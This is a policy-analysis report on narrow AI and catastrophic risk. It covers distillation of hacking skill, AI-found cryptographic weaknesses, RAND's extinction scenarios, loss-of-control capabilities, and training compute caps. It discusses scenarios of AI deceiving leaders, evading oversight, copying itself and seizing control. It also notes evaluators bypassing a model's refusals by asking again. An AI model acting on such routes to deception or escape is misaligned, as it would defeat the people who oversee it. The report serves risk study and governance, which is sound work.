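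A harness contains its designers' knowledge of where flaws tend to be and how to check for them. People again supply part of what the system lacks, but only once, and the harness can then run on thousands of programs. For someone worried about narrow systems, this is more troubling than a test in which an expert has to isolate each piece of code by hand.

Small models can still be general. The open-weight models in *HoF-Bench* have between 21 billion and 284 billion weights, of which they use 3 to 13 billion at a time. They include GPT-OSS 20B, a general chatbot that can also discuss history or write a poem. Results like these suggest that hacking may not require an enormous model, but they don't show that hacking is possible without broad training.

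### Passing the skill to a specialised model

With distillation, a developer might get around the need for broad training by letting somebody else pay for it. If the large "teacher" model assigns probability *p*(*y*) to each possible answer *y*, and the small "student" that imitates it assigns *q*(*y*), training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ *p*(*y*) ln *q*(*y*),

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives a piece of code an 80% chance of being flawed. A student that says 50% scores 0.69, and one that says 80% scores 0.50. The student can learn this judgement without ever reading the books, news and conversations in the teacher's training data.

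Reasonable evidence suggests that distillation can help small models find flaws. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) uses small models on ordinary graphics chips. It cites several attempts from 2025, including R2Vul, which combines distillation with reinforcement learning. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tested how well systems could search a whole software project for the files containing a flaw. General models with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse than conventional scanning tools, and only models trained specifically for the task beat those tools. A general model's size did not reliably predict its performance.

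Much less is known about distilling the ability to write difficult exploits or run long operations. Recordings of successful attacks could serve as training examples. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 10,000 successful runs would total about $1.7 million, which a government or large company could easily afford. But if all the runs were on Zero Energy, the student model might learn little that works on other targets. It could fail in situations that its training rarely covered, as KataGo did against the ring attack.

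The companies that run the best teacher models can make copying harder by refusing dangerous requests, watching for suspicious customers and concealing how a model reached its answer. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* found that models available only through their developers' interfaces had 88 to 96% of their reasoning hidden, so a student model would mostly see the conclusions. These obstacles largely disappear when the teacher is an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute notes that nobody can monitor private copies, and it got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. At the time of its tests, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

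A successful student model would not necessarily be narrow. It would probably start as a small general language model, and Michaud and colleagues' work on creating narrow systems shows that unwanted abilities can be hard to remove. If a developer did remove them, the result would be a dangerous hacking system with little world knowledge that had learned its skill from a system with much more. Broad training might then be necessary to develop the skill initially but not to use it.

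### One discovery with very wide reach

Passing on a discovery sometimes requires no training. A new method for solving a mathematical problem can be written as an ordinary program that anyone can copy and that needs no information about the world. This is serious for cryptography, because the encryption that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard for an attacker to solve.

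*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two early examples of AI helping to find weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. They also found a new attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but it works only when AES scrambles data in fewer rounds than real systems use. Neither result affected any system in use.

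In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing programming mistakes would not remove them.

The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for *post-quantum* cryptography. Those standards are designed to resist future quantum computers and use different mathematics. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

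*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. They also haven't said whether the findings break those standards or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. The danger therefore remains very uncertain. Even with a complete break, an attacker would still need access to encrypted data or connections, and might need a lot of computing power.

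The announcement is also weak evidence about whether such a discovery requires a general system, because the companies said little about the models involved and a system trained only on mathematics might have found the same weaknesses. The program that uses such a discovery could contain as little knowledge of the world as NotPetya did, whichever kind of system makes the discovery.

Defenders have time to prepare in this case because the discoverers warned them. A hostile government could keep a similar discovery secret. Even after someone detected its attacks, organisations would have to replace the affected cryptography in every system that used it.

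## Scenario studies of global catastrophe and extinction

No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so researchers must use hypothetical scenarios to study how severe the damage could be. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, RAND Corporation researchers examined scenarios for human extinction and concluded that even an AI trying to kill everyone would find it extremely hard. Other writers are more worried, partly because they consider different outcomes.

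### What scenario analysis can and cannot show

A scenario study starts with a hazard and lists the steps between it and the harm. At each step, the researcher asks what the AI would need, who could stop it and whether any physical limit makes the step impossible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a very short example in which the hazard is a superintelligent AI that makes bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. The paper also notes that discussions of sudden loss of control rarely include concrete scenarios.

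The probability of a chain of events is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given the ones before it. A five-step chain has about a 3% chance of happening if each step has a 50% chance, and about a 33% chance if each step has an 80% chance. There are no records of past AI catastrophes to show which figure is closer, and Kasirzadeh notes that data for unprecedented risks are scarce or unreliable. Even a perfect estimate for one chain would leave out routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

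Scenarios are useful for finding limits and weak points. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares scenario work to NASA's planning for space missions. Engineers can prepare for a part's failure if they show that it is plausible enough to deserve attention, without having to prove that it will happen.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the RAND study, explains its reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of society that left survivors.

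Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear war would most likely not cause human extinction. Even if the nine nuclear-armed countries launched all of their warheads, a little over 12,000, people are so numerous and spread out that enough would most likely survive to rebuild the species. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

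The team also considered how AI might bring about a nuclear launch. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes three possibilities, though its headline is misleading because the researchers analysed scenarios rather than playing them out. A government could deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with political messages or falsified technical data, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons through computer networks. A narrow warning system could have much the same effect as falsified data without any intent to deceive, as the false alarm of 1983 nearly did.

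The RAND researchers found *pathogens* harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 5,000 survivors out of about eight billion people, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%, including people on remote islands and in sealed shelters. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill almost everyone it reached. The AI would then have to hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves, while the power stations and data centres it relied on were losing their staff. The researchers couldn't decide whether extinction was likely, but they couldn't rule it out.

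*Geoengineering*, meaning deliberate changes to the climate, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Making 300 million tonnes in ten years would take about 82,000 tonnes a day, which would be very hard to hide. According to the RAND report, geoengineering of this kind is a true extinction threat, but it is unclear what AI would contribute.

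The routes could also combine. Nuclear strikes could kill the survivors of a pandemic, so the disease would not need to be as lethal, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer still argues that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

### The four capabilities

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. The first column below lists them. The other two columns are inferences from the evidence on narrow systems, not RAND's findings.

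| What the AI would need | Does it require broad knowledge? | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Not if somebody sets it | A person or group that wants everyone dead |
| Control of key physical systems | Not to use them, but perhaps to obtain access | Operators who grant access, or narrow hacking systems |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Yes, if the deception has to last | Human accomplices, with narrow systems for tricks such as fake emails |
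| The ability to survive without human maintainers | Probably, because it involves power, repairs and manufacturing | Many specialised robots, or accomplices while they are alive |

People could supply the objective, and many narrow systems already control physical equipment. According to another RAND paper, a software update might one day give a hostile AI control of millions of robots, although existing security practices could reduce that danger. A faulty or malicious update could cause harm without containing any knowledge of the robots' surroundings, just as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed ordinary computers.

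Long-term deception is a much greater obstacle for a narrow system. A program can send a convincing email without knowing much about its recipient, but hiding a chemical industry from inspectors, neighbours and its own workers for ten years would require a plan for dealing with all of them. Human conspirators could supply that plan, but one of them might reveal it.

An AI may not always need to survive without human maintainers to cause extinction. It would need to in a pandemic, because it would have to search for survivors. For geoengineering, The Sociable lists only three requirements from RAND's report: organising the manufacture of the gases, hiding it and intending extinction. If the gases stay in the air for centuries, they will keep heating the planet after the last machine stops. RAND's requirement that an AI have all four capabilities therefore looks too strict for this route. Keeping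 such a project secret for long enough still seems unlikely.

### Control first, extinction later

Critics of the RAND report object that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to win. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. They argue that an AI that forced a similar surrender everywhere could make people build whatever weapons it wanted, or set one part of the population against another, and take as long as it liked to kill everyone. The critics also doubt that three human researchers can list the methods available to something much more intelligent than they are.

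The objection is a good reason not to treat RAND's result as an estimate of existential risk. Permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies afterwards, and the study wasn't designed to examine it. An AI that took control first would also avoid most of the difficulty of finding isolated survivors and running power stations without staff.

The example of the Dutch surrender does less to show that narrow systems are dangerous, though. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could state its terms, recognise a surrender, appoint officials and punish disobedience. A swarm of drones that identified and attacked people could be just as frightening, but it could not accept a surrender or govern afterwards. To gain control before causing extinction, an AI would need the broad model of people that narrow systems lack, unless human rulers were using it as a weapon.

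### Catastrophes at the narrow stage

Turchin and Denkenberger cover a much wider range of scenarios than RAND. They classify the scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by whose choices or mistakes drive the disaster. The stages run from narrow AI through "young" AI, which is slightly above human level and fighting for its survival, to "mature" AI that has taken over the Earth. They divide the narrow stage into systems that already existed when they wrote and "robotic brains" with some command of language, such as those of military drones or home robots.

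| Source of the disaster | Existing narrow AI | Robotic brains |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Accident in critical infrastructure | Wrong command to a robot army |
| Human terror | AI used in dangerous biotechnology | Swarms of killer drones |
| People taking risks for gain | Decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI | Early adoption of untested AI |
| The AI's own errors | None listed | Self-improving ransomware |
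| Many agents interacting | Mass unemployment | An economy that no longer needs people |
| AI used only as a tool | Help with other weapons of mass destruction | An extremely addictive drug |

Turchin and Denkenberger offer the entries as examples and leave estimating their relative probabilities to later work. People or their institutions play the main part in nearly all of them. The chief exception is *ransomware*, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a version that uses the money to pay people to install it on more computers or write new features for it.

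The ransomware could recruit helpers without understanding them by following a fixed rule, such as paying a tenth of each ransom to whoever supplied the code that collected it. This would partly solve the problem that stopped the narrow hacking system described earlier from hiring anyone. Programmers who wanted the money would bring their own knowledge of banks, hospitals and police methods, and the versions of the ransomware that earned the most would spread. The program's makers would still have to design the payment scheme, and governments could arrest the programmers or freeze the exchanges where they cashed out their earnings. The scenario makes lasting criminal damage plausible, but it doesn't explain how the program would come to rule anyone.

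Turchin and Denkenberger think that a virus attacking one kind of target, such as cars or factories, wouldn't cause extinction. The danger comes from many viruses appearing at once, or from a single virus that can enter almost every computer and is designed to do as much damage as possible. Power, transport and food production increasingly depend on computers, so all of them could fail together. If such viruses appeared gradually, security companies could prepare and operators could disconnect the most vulnerable machines, but a surprise attack would leave no time for either.

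A narrow system could also help people gain lasting power. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that the secret service of a nuclear superpower might use one to exploit its existing advantages in weapons, money and information. Worldwide surveillance could then support a global dictatorship. This partly addresses doubts about how human rulers could make their control permanent, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect such a society to be fragile.

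They are more sceptical about drones, which they consider more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Cheap manufacturing and accurate targeting could still turn swarms into weapons of mass destruction, and an arms race might end in an accidental world war, much as in the flash war argument. A rough calculation supports their scepticism about extinction. At two drones per death, the rate assumed earlier, killing eight billion people would take 16 billion drones, or 8,000 years of production at Ukraine's 2024 rate. Factories could in theory work a thousand times faster and finish in eight years, but the drones would still have to reach people in mines, forests and submarines, and people could attack the factories during those years.

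### Many small failures

Most of these scenarios fit what Kasirzadeh calls the *decisive* hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is a single abrupt event. The slow erosion of society's ability to cope, described earlier, fits the *accumulative* hypothesis, in which no single system has to be capable of ending civilisation.

Simple devices can do things together that none could do alone, as relays did in the 2003 blackout. It is harder to determine whether such effects could grow into something permanent.

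Suppose, with invented numbers, that narrow systems cause major software failures and the available engineers need ten days to repair each one. If one failure happens every 30 days, the engineers finish each repair before the next failure. If one happens every seven days, they fall three days further behind each week and have about five months of unfinished work after a year, even though no single failure is worse than before. If an unrepaired failure also slows the other repairs, for example by cutting off the engineers' electricity, the backlog grows even faster.

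But a backlog isn't an irreversible collapse. Governments could train more engineers, repair hospitals before online shops and ban the systems that kept failing. An accumulative catastrophe requires some reason why they wouldn't. Bales suggests four:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Repeated crises could exhaust institutions, as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
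- Wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and have little reason to stop it.
- Disinformation could prevent the public from agreeing on what was wrong.

Bales intends only to show that this path is plausible, and deliberately concentrates on ways things could go badly. Bales acknowledges that the same crises might instead provoke stricter rules. Some of the harms come mainly from general systems, since language models are well suited to writing disinformation, but facial recognition and autonomous weapons can be narrow.

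People could also lose control without a collapse. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to systems that pursue measurable targets such as profit or economic growth. Anyone who stopped using them would fall behind competitors who didn't. Bales calls this systemic control loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise argues that people can lose control even if no AI gains it. If the loss were permanent and its results bad enough, it would be an existential catastrophe but not a takeover, because no AI would have had to defeat anyone.

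There is a little evidence that people become dependent on specialised tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI, cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI support. This effect is far less severe than a society losing its ability to govern itself. The report calls the idea that such effects could accumulate until they crossed a threshold "highly speculative", and notes that researchers have no good way to measure it.

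Accumulated damage might matter most by making takeover easier for another agent. Bales points out that an AI could seize control with less ability if society were already divided, exhausted and dependent on machines. Narrow systems could weaken society in these ways even if only a general system could then take control.

### The capabilities needed for loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its main account of loss of control to systems that actively undermine control. For this to happen, the systems must be capable of undermining control, they must tend to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding equipment is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. Together, these three factors are close to what "reach" means here.

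The assessment names seven relevant capabilities, though it notes that experts disagree about the exact combination. The seven are an AI's abilities to act autonomously on long plans, deceive others, infer what people believe and want, use information about its own situation, evade oversight, persuade people, and copy or adapt itself. Narrow systems can have simple forms of some of these. NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine, and a trading agent with one extra variable could evade its bank's risk desk. Inferring people's motives and changing their minds would be much harder without broad knowledge. RAND's list also includes deception and persuasion, but only RAND requires the AI to operate without human maintainers. An AI that controlled living people could make them maintain it.

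In February 2026, the assessment judged that existing systems couldn't cause loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and failed when they met unexpected obstacles. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network shows that this evidence quickly became outdated. However, the network had no defenders, and succeeding against it is only part of what an AI would need to do to cause loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) describes the experimental findings as evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control. It adds that people might also lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

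The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, like the 2025 edition, defines loss of control only for general-purpose systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts that definition but distinguishes adversarial from accidental cases, a distinction that is also useful for narrow systems. In adversarial loss of control, an AI works against the people trying to contain it. Accidental loss of control can result from many systems interacting faster than people can oversee them, or from society's long dependence on AI.

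Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases because the dangerous behaviour stops once the systems are disconnected. Adversarial cases call for escalating measures, up to shutting down power supplies, and people must remove the threat before reconnecting anything. Narrow systems seem more likely to cause accidental cases. A circuit breaker suits a runaway market, but it would help much less if a country's power grid operators had forgotten how to run the grid without the software.

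### Where the studies disagree

These studies describe several ways AI without broad knowledge could contribute to a global catastrophe, especially through nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. They agree much less about how likely this is. A separate RAND analysis from November 2025 concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight add protection. Whether the 1983 false alarm supports or weakens that view depends on how typical Petrov's caution was.

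Scenario studies disagree about extinction partly because they define it differently. *Extinction of the human species* defines it as eliminating virtually everyone, in every environment, and leaving any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. RAND applies a similar standard. Turchin and Denkenberger also count the end of civilisation, even if a few million scattered people survive. The substantive disagreement is about whether extinction requires intent. RAND's researchers found no plausible extinction scenario without somebody seeking it, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger think a cyberweapon built to attack one enemy could accidentally attack the whole world. Their extinction scenario depends on billions of autonomous robots that don't yet exist, so RAND's position is stronger for now.

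None of these studies describes in detail how a narrow system could gain lasting control by itself. In Turchin and Denkenberger's account, the strategic advantage belongs to the AI's owner, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse does not require anyone to be in control. RAND's hypothetical AI has to deceive people long enough to finish its work. Of the capabilities RAND lists, this would be the hardest for a narrow system to acquire.

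## Which narrow systems a training compute cap would catch

A training compute cap would miss most of the narrow systems described so far, because training them takes far less computation than any limit governments or researchers have seriously suggested. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since the main supporters of caps want to prevent a takeover by a superintelligent general system and expect other rules to deal with trading programs, weapons and malware.

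### Why regulators count computation

Developers learn what an AI system can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the reason for limiting compute rather than banning systems with particular capabilities, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

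Developers can estimate training compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, a data-centre chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. By the same method, 10,000 A100s could perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Heim and Koessler also estimate that chip time costs roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, so a high threshold does not affect small companies.

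Outsiders can check these figures without seeing a developer's code or data, because cloud companies already record chip use for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise what they are doing. Governments have been slow to use these methods. Ansari found that the rules in the EU and the United States relied on figures developers reported themselves.

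Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and it doesn't reflect a system's reach. More compute usually reduces a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors usually bring more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk. Heim and Koessler point out that all three relationships are imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They recommend using it only as a first filter, then testing the model to decide which safety measures its developer must take.

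### The main thresholds

Most existing thresholds are milder than a cap and only give developers extra duties.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using models from before the treaty but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

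Aguirre proposes setting the ban much higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and also limiting the speed at which a system can run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the MIRI researchers use as their standard unit.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, model tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
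| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety information and incident reports | Took effect in January 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
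| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ | Ban on further training of older models | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban on training | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Registration and compute reports | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban on training | Proposal |

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) lists the EU threshold as in force. A developer that passes the threshold in either the EU or the Californian law can keep training if it meets the extra duties, so neither law is strictly a cap.

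Both laws also have a test of generality. The EU threshold applies only to general-purpose models, which the AI Act defines as showing "significant generality" and competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks. California's law covers only foundation models, which it also defines by their wide range of uses. A program that could only trade shares would therefore fall outside both thresholds, even if its owner trained it with 10²⁷ FLOP. A hacking system built from a language model is harder to classify, because it may keep enough of the model's other abilities to count as general.

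A developer can try to show that a model above the EU threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a general-purpose model below it does pose one. Neither provision covers narrow models. The Act regulates many of them through separate requirements for high-risk uses, which don't depend on compute, but Aguirre notes that it exempts military AI altogether.

### How much compute a champion drone needed

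Swift is an autonomous racing drone that flew against three human champions. It is a useful test of these thresholds because its researchers reported exactly how they trained it. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Swift uses a camera and motion sensors to work out where it is on the course, then chooses its thrust and rotation. It has no information about its opponent, and a change in the lighting can make it fail.

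Swift learned to fly by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The main training took 100 million simulated steps and 50 minutes on one workstation with an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Kaufmann and colleagues then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the data to make the simulator more realistic, and trained Swift for another 20 million steps, which would have taken ten more minutes at the same speed.

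An upper limit doesn't require the card's exact speed. Suppose that it had run for the full hour as fast as an H100, a far more powerful chip that Scher and colleagues rate at 990 trillion FLOP per second. The total would be

990 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

That is about 2,800 times less than 10²², the lowest threshold in the table. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²², so a single H100 would take about 117 days.

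The extra training may have used more computation than its number of steps suggests. Heim and Koessler cite data that put it at about twice the computation of the main training, rather than a fifth. That would raise the upper limit to 8.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is still over 1,000 times too low for the cap to catch. The estimate leaves out the training of a small network that spots the racing gates, but that training would have needed months on an H100 to change the result. Swift's training probably used far less computation than the upper limit, because the network that flies the drone has only about 21,000 weights.

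Racing through known gates is much easier than finding and hitting a target in a war. A weapon would need more varied training, but its developers could use 1,000 times the upper limit on Swift's training compute and still stay below 10²² FLOP.

Training compute can be roughly estimated for other narrow systems too. The colluding traders trained for up to 50 billion rounds, which comes to 5 × 10¹² FLOP if each round took 100 operations. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold took about 100,000 times less compute to train than GPT-4. The main ring attacker against KataGo needed more than 2,200 days on a V100, and the figure below assumes the V100 was as fast as the newer A100.

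| System | Rough training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Two colluding traders | 5 × 10¹² | 2 billion times less |
| Swift | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ at most | At least 2,800 times less |
| AlphaFold | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 10 to 100 times less |
| Ring attacker against KataGo | Up to about 6 × 10²² | Up to 6 times more |

Of these four, the only one that might have needed the inspectors' approval is a program that amateurs can beat at Go.

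### Exemptions, risk tiers and liability

Some narrow systems need a lot of compute, and the MIRI draft treaty could allow them to be trained above its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe. The body would oversee the training, and either the United States or China could veto its decision. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, but MIRI's *Summary* says the draft explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

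These exemptions make sense for a treaty against superintelligence, but they would be a poor guide to which narrow systems are safe, because the same medical technology used to design a drug might be used to design a poison. Scher and colleagues also give image recognition as an example of an "obviously-safe" system that their definition of AI should not cover. Image recognition won't produce a superintelligence, but it lets a drone pick out a tank without a human pilot.

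Aguirre's proposal would regulate many more narrow systems because it doesn't rely on compute alone but also sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
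| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

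Aguirre counts trading bots as strongly autonomous, so an ordinary one would be in RT-1 and one that traded as well as human experts would be in RT-2. Swift would presumably be in RT-2 as well. Its developers would then have to register it, pay for audits and produce a safety case (a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low), even though it used almost no compute.

Aguirre also suggests that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier than its properties indicate, even if it is narrow and only answers questions. He further suggests that governments consider banning some types of AI whatever their size, including systems that copy themselves and evolve or that are designed to escape containment. Such a ban would cover the narrow AI virus that Turchin and Denkenberger imagine.

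For narrow systems, liability is a weaker part of the proposal. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under fault-based liability, victims generally have to show that somebody was careless. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, but would let developers of narrow systems return to fault-based liability if an agency or approved auditor accepted their safety case.

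Suppose an expert trading agent learned to manipulate prices and ruined a pension fund. The fund might have to prove that the developer should have foreseen a strategy that nobody had programmed. Aguirre argues against fault-based liability for general systems because fault is hard to trace when many parties build a system that nobody fully understands. The same argument applies to this agent. Strict liability could discourage useful narrow tools and push developers towards general ones, which is a reason to exempt narrow systems, but it would be safer not to exempt those with very wide reach.

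### A lower threshold for biology

The revoked US order tried to catch narrow systems another way, by setting a lower threshold for one dangerous subject. Developers had to report a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or the building blocks of proteins, if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, by July 2024 one model was estimated to exceed the biological threshold, while no developer had officially reported a model above the general one.

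A domain-specific threshold can work only if extra compute reliably makes models in that domain more dangerous, and if few enough people can afford the compute for regulators to oversee them all. Heim and Koessler are unsure that biology meets either condition. They distinguish language models trained on biological data, for which a threshold might make sense, from specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which depend more on data quality and generally need about 100 times less compute than general models. A threshold low enough to include these tools could cover a very large number of laboratories.

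The order's rule for biological models also had a loophole. It applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could have avoided it by adding ordinary text until the sequences were a minority of the data. This would have used more compute, but possibly not enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Such a threshold would work much less well for drone guidance, since anyone with a home computer and the right software can train something like Swift. Hacking is more promising because the models best at it so far are large general ones. But nearly all large language models are trained on computer code, so regulators would struggle to tell which were hacking models before testing them.

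### The defence that caps are for takeover

Supporters of caps can accept nearly everything said so far. Scher and colleagues list large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons, war and oppression among the dangers of AI, but write that "humanity can probably survive them". Their treaty is meant to prevent a danger they consider irreversible, an AI system permanently disempowering people. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which Swift couldn't do.

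This defence has some support, because no one has given a detailed account of how a narrow system could take over. Aguirre argues that massive computation is the only known way to build powerful general systems, so a limit on computation targets the systems most likely to take over. A cap could also reduce the danger from narrow systems indirectly, by leaving fewer powerful general models that other developers could copy skills from or that could help to design weapons.

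Survival is a very low standard for the defence to rely on, because humanity would survive a pandemic that killed 800 million people. Scher and colleagues don't suggest ignoring such dangers, and they expect their treaty to reduce some of them. But a government that adopted only a cap would do little about narrow systems that could contribute to a disaster of that size.

It is also uncertain how low a cap would have to be to prevent a takeover. MIRI calls its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP a "gamble" that this much compute isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available before the treaty. Aguirre's limit is 1,000 times higher and would allow far more capable systems. He calls compute a blunt tool and says a limit probably wouldn't prevent general systems powerful enough to cause severe disruption unless it were quite low. For those systems, he relies on liability and the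 risk tiers.

A cap on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures. They judged then that there was still time to stop before such a model existed. OpenAI's Astra models have since broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, so it is harder to be confident that limits on new training would be enough.

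### Four ways to get more from less training

*Beyond Training* cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can get the abilities of a very large model while staying below a threshold. They can give a smaller model extra training, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model they already have, or let a model do more computation when people use it. Most of these methods could help build a narrow system as well as a general one.

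Distillation can pass on at least some hacking skill, but people disagree about which compute to count when a model is trained this way. For example, a developer might train a teacher model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then use its answers to train a small hacking model with 10²¹ FLOP.

- Aguirre would include the teacher's training, so the small model would count as slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Scher and colleagues count the computation that adjusts a model's own weights, which would apparently put the small model at 10²¹, below even their monitoring threshold.
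- The EU AI Act says that the total should include extra training and the generation of artificial training data, but it would have to treat the hacking model as general-purpose before its threshold applied.
- Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later training is usually a small addition and many different companies may do it.

Aguirre's method is the best of these at showing where a narrow system's skill came from, but his ban at 10²⁷ FLOP wouldn't stop this model. His method would also be hard to enforce if the teacher was an open-weight model running on a private computer, since nobody else would know the developer had used it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and say it isn't feasible to stop people from using the ones that anyone can download.

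A training compute cap also misses *inference compute*, the computation a system performs while people are using it. KataGo becomes much stronger when it searches more positions before each move, though its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* found that no existing threshold rule imposes any duty based on inference compute. Aguirre's speed limit would fill this gap for the largest systems, but a narrow system would hardly ever run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

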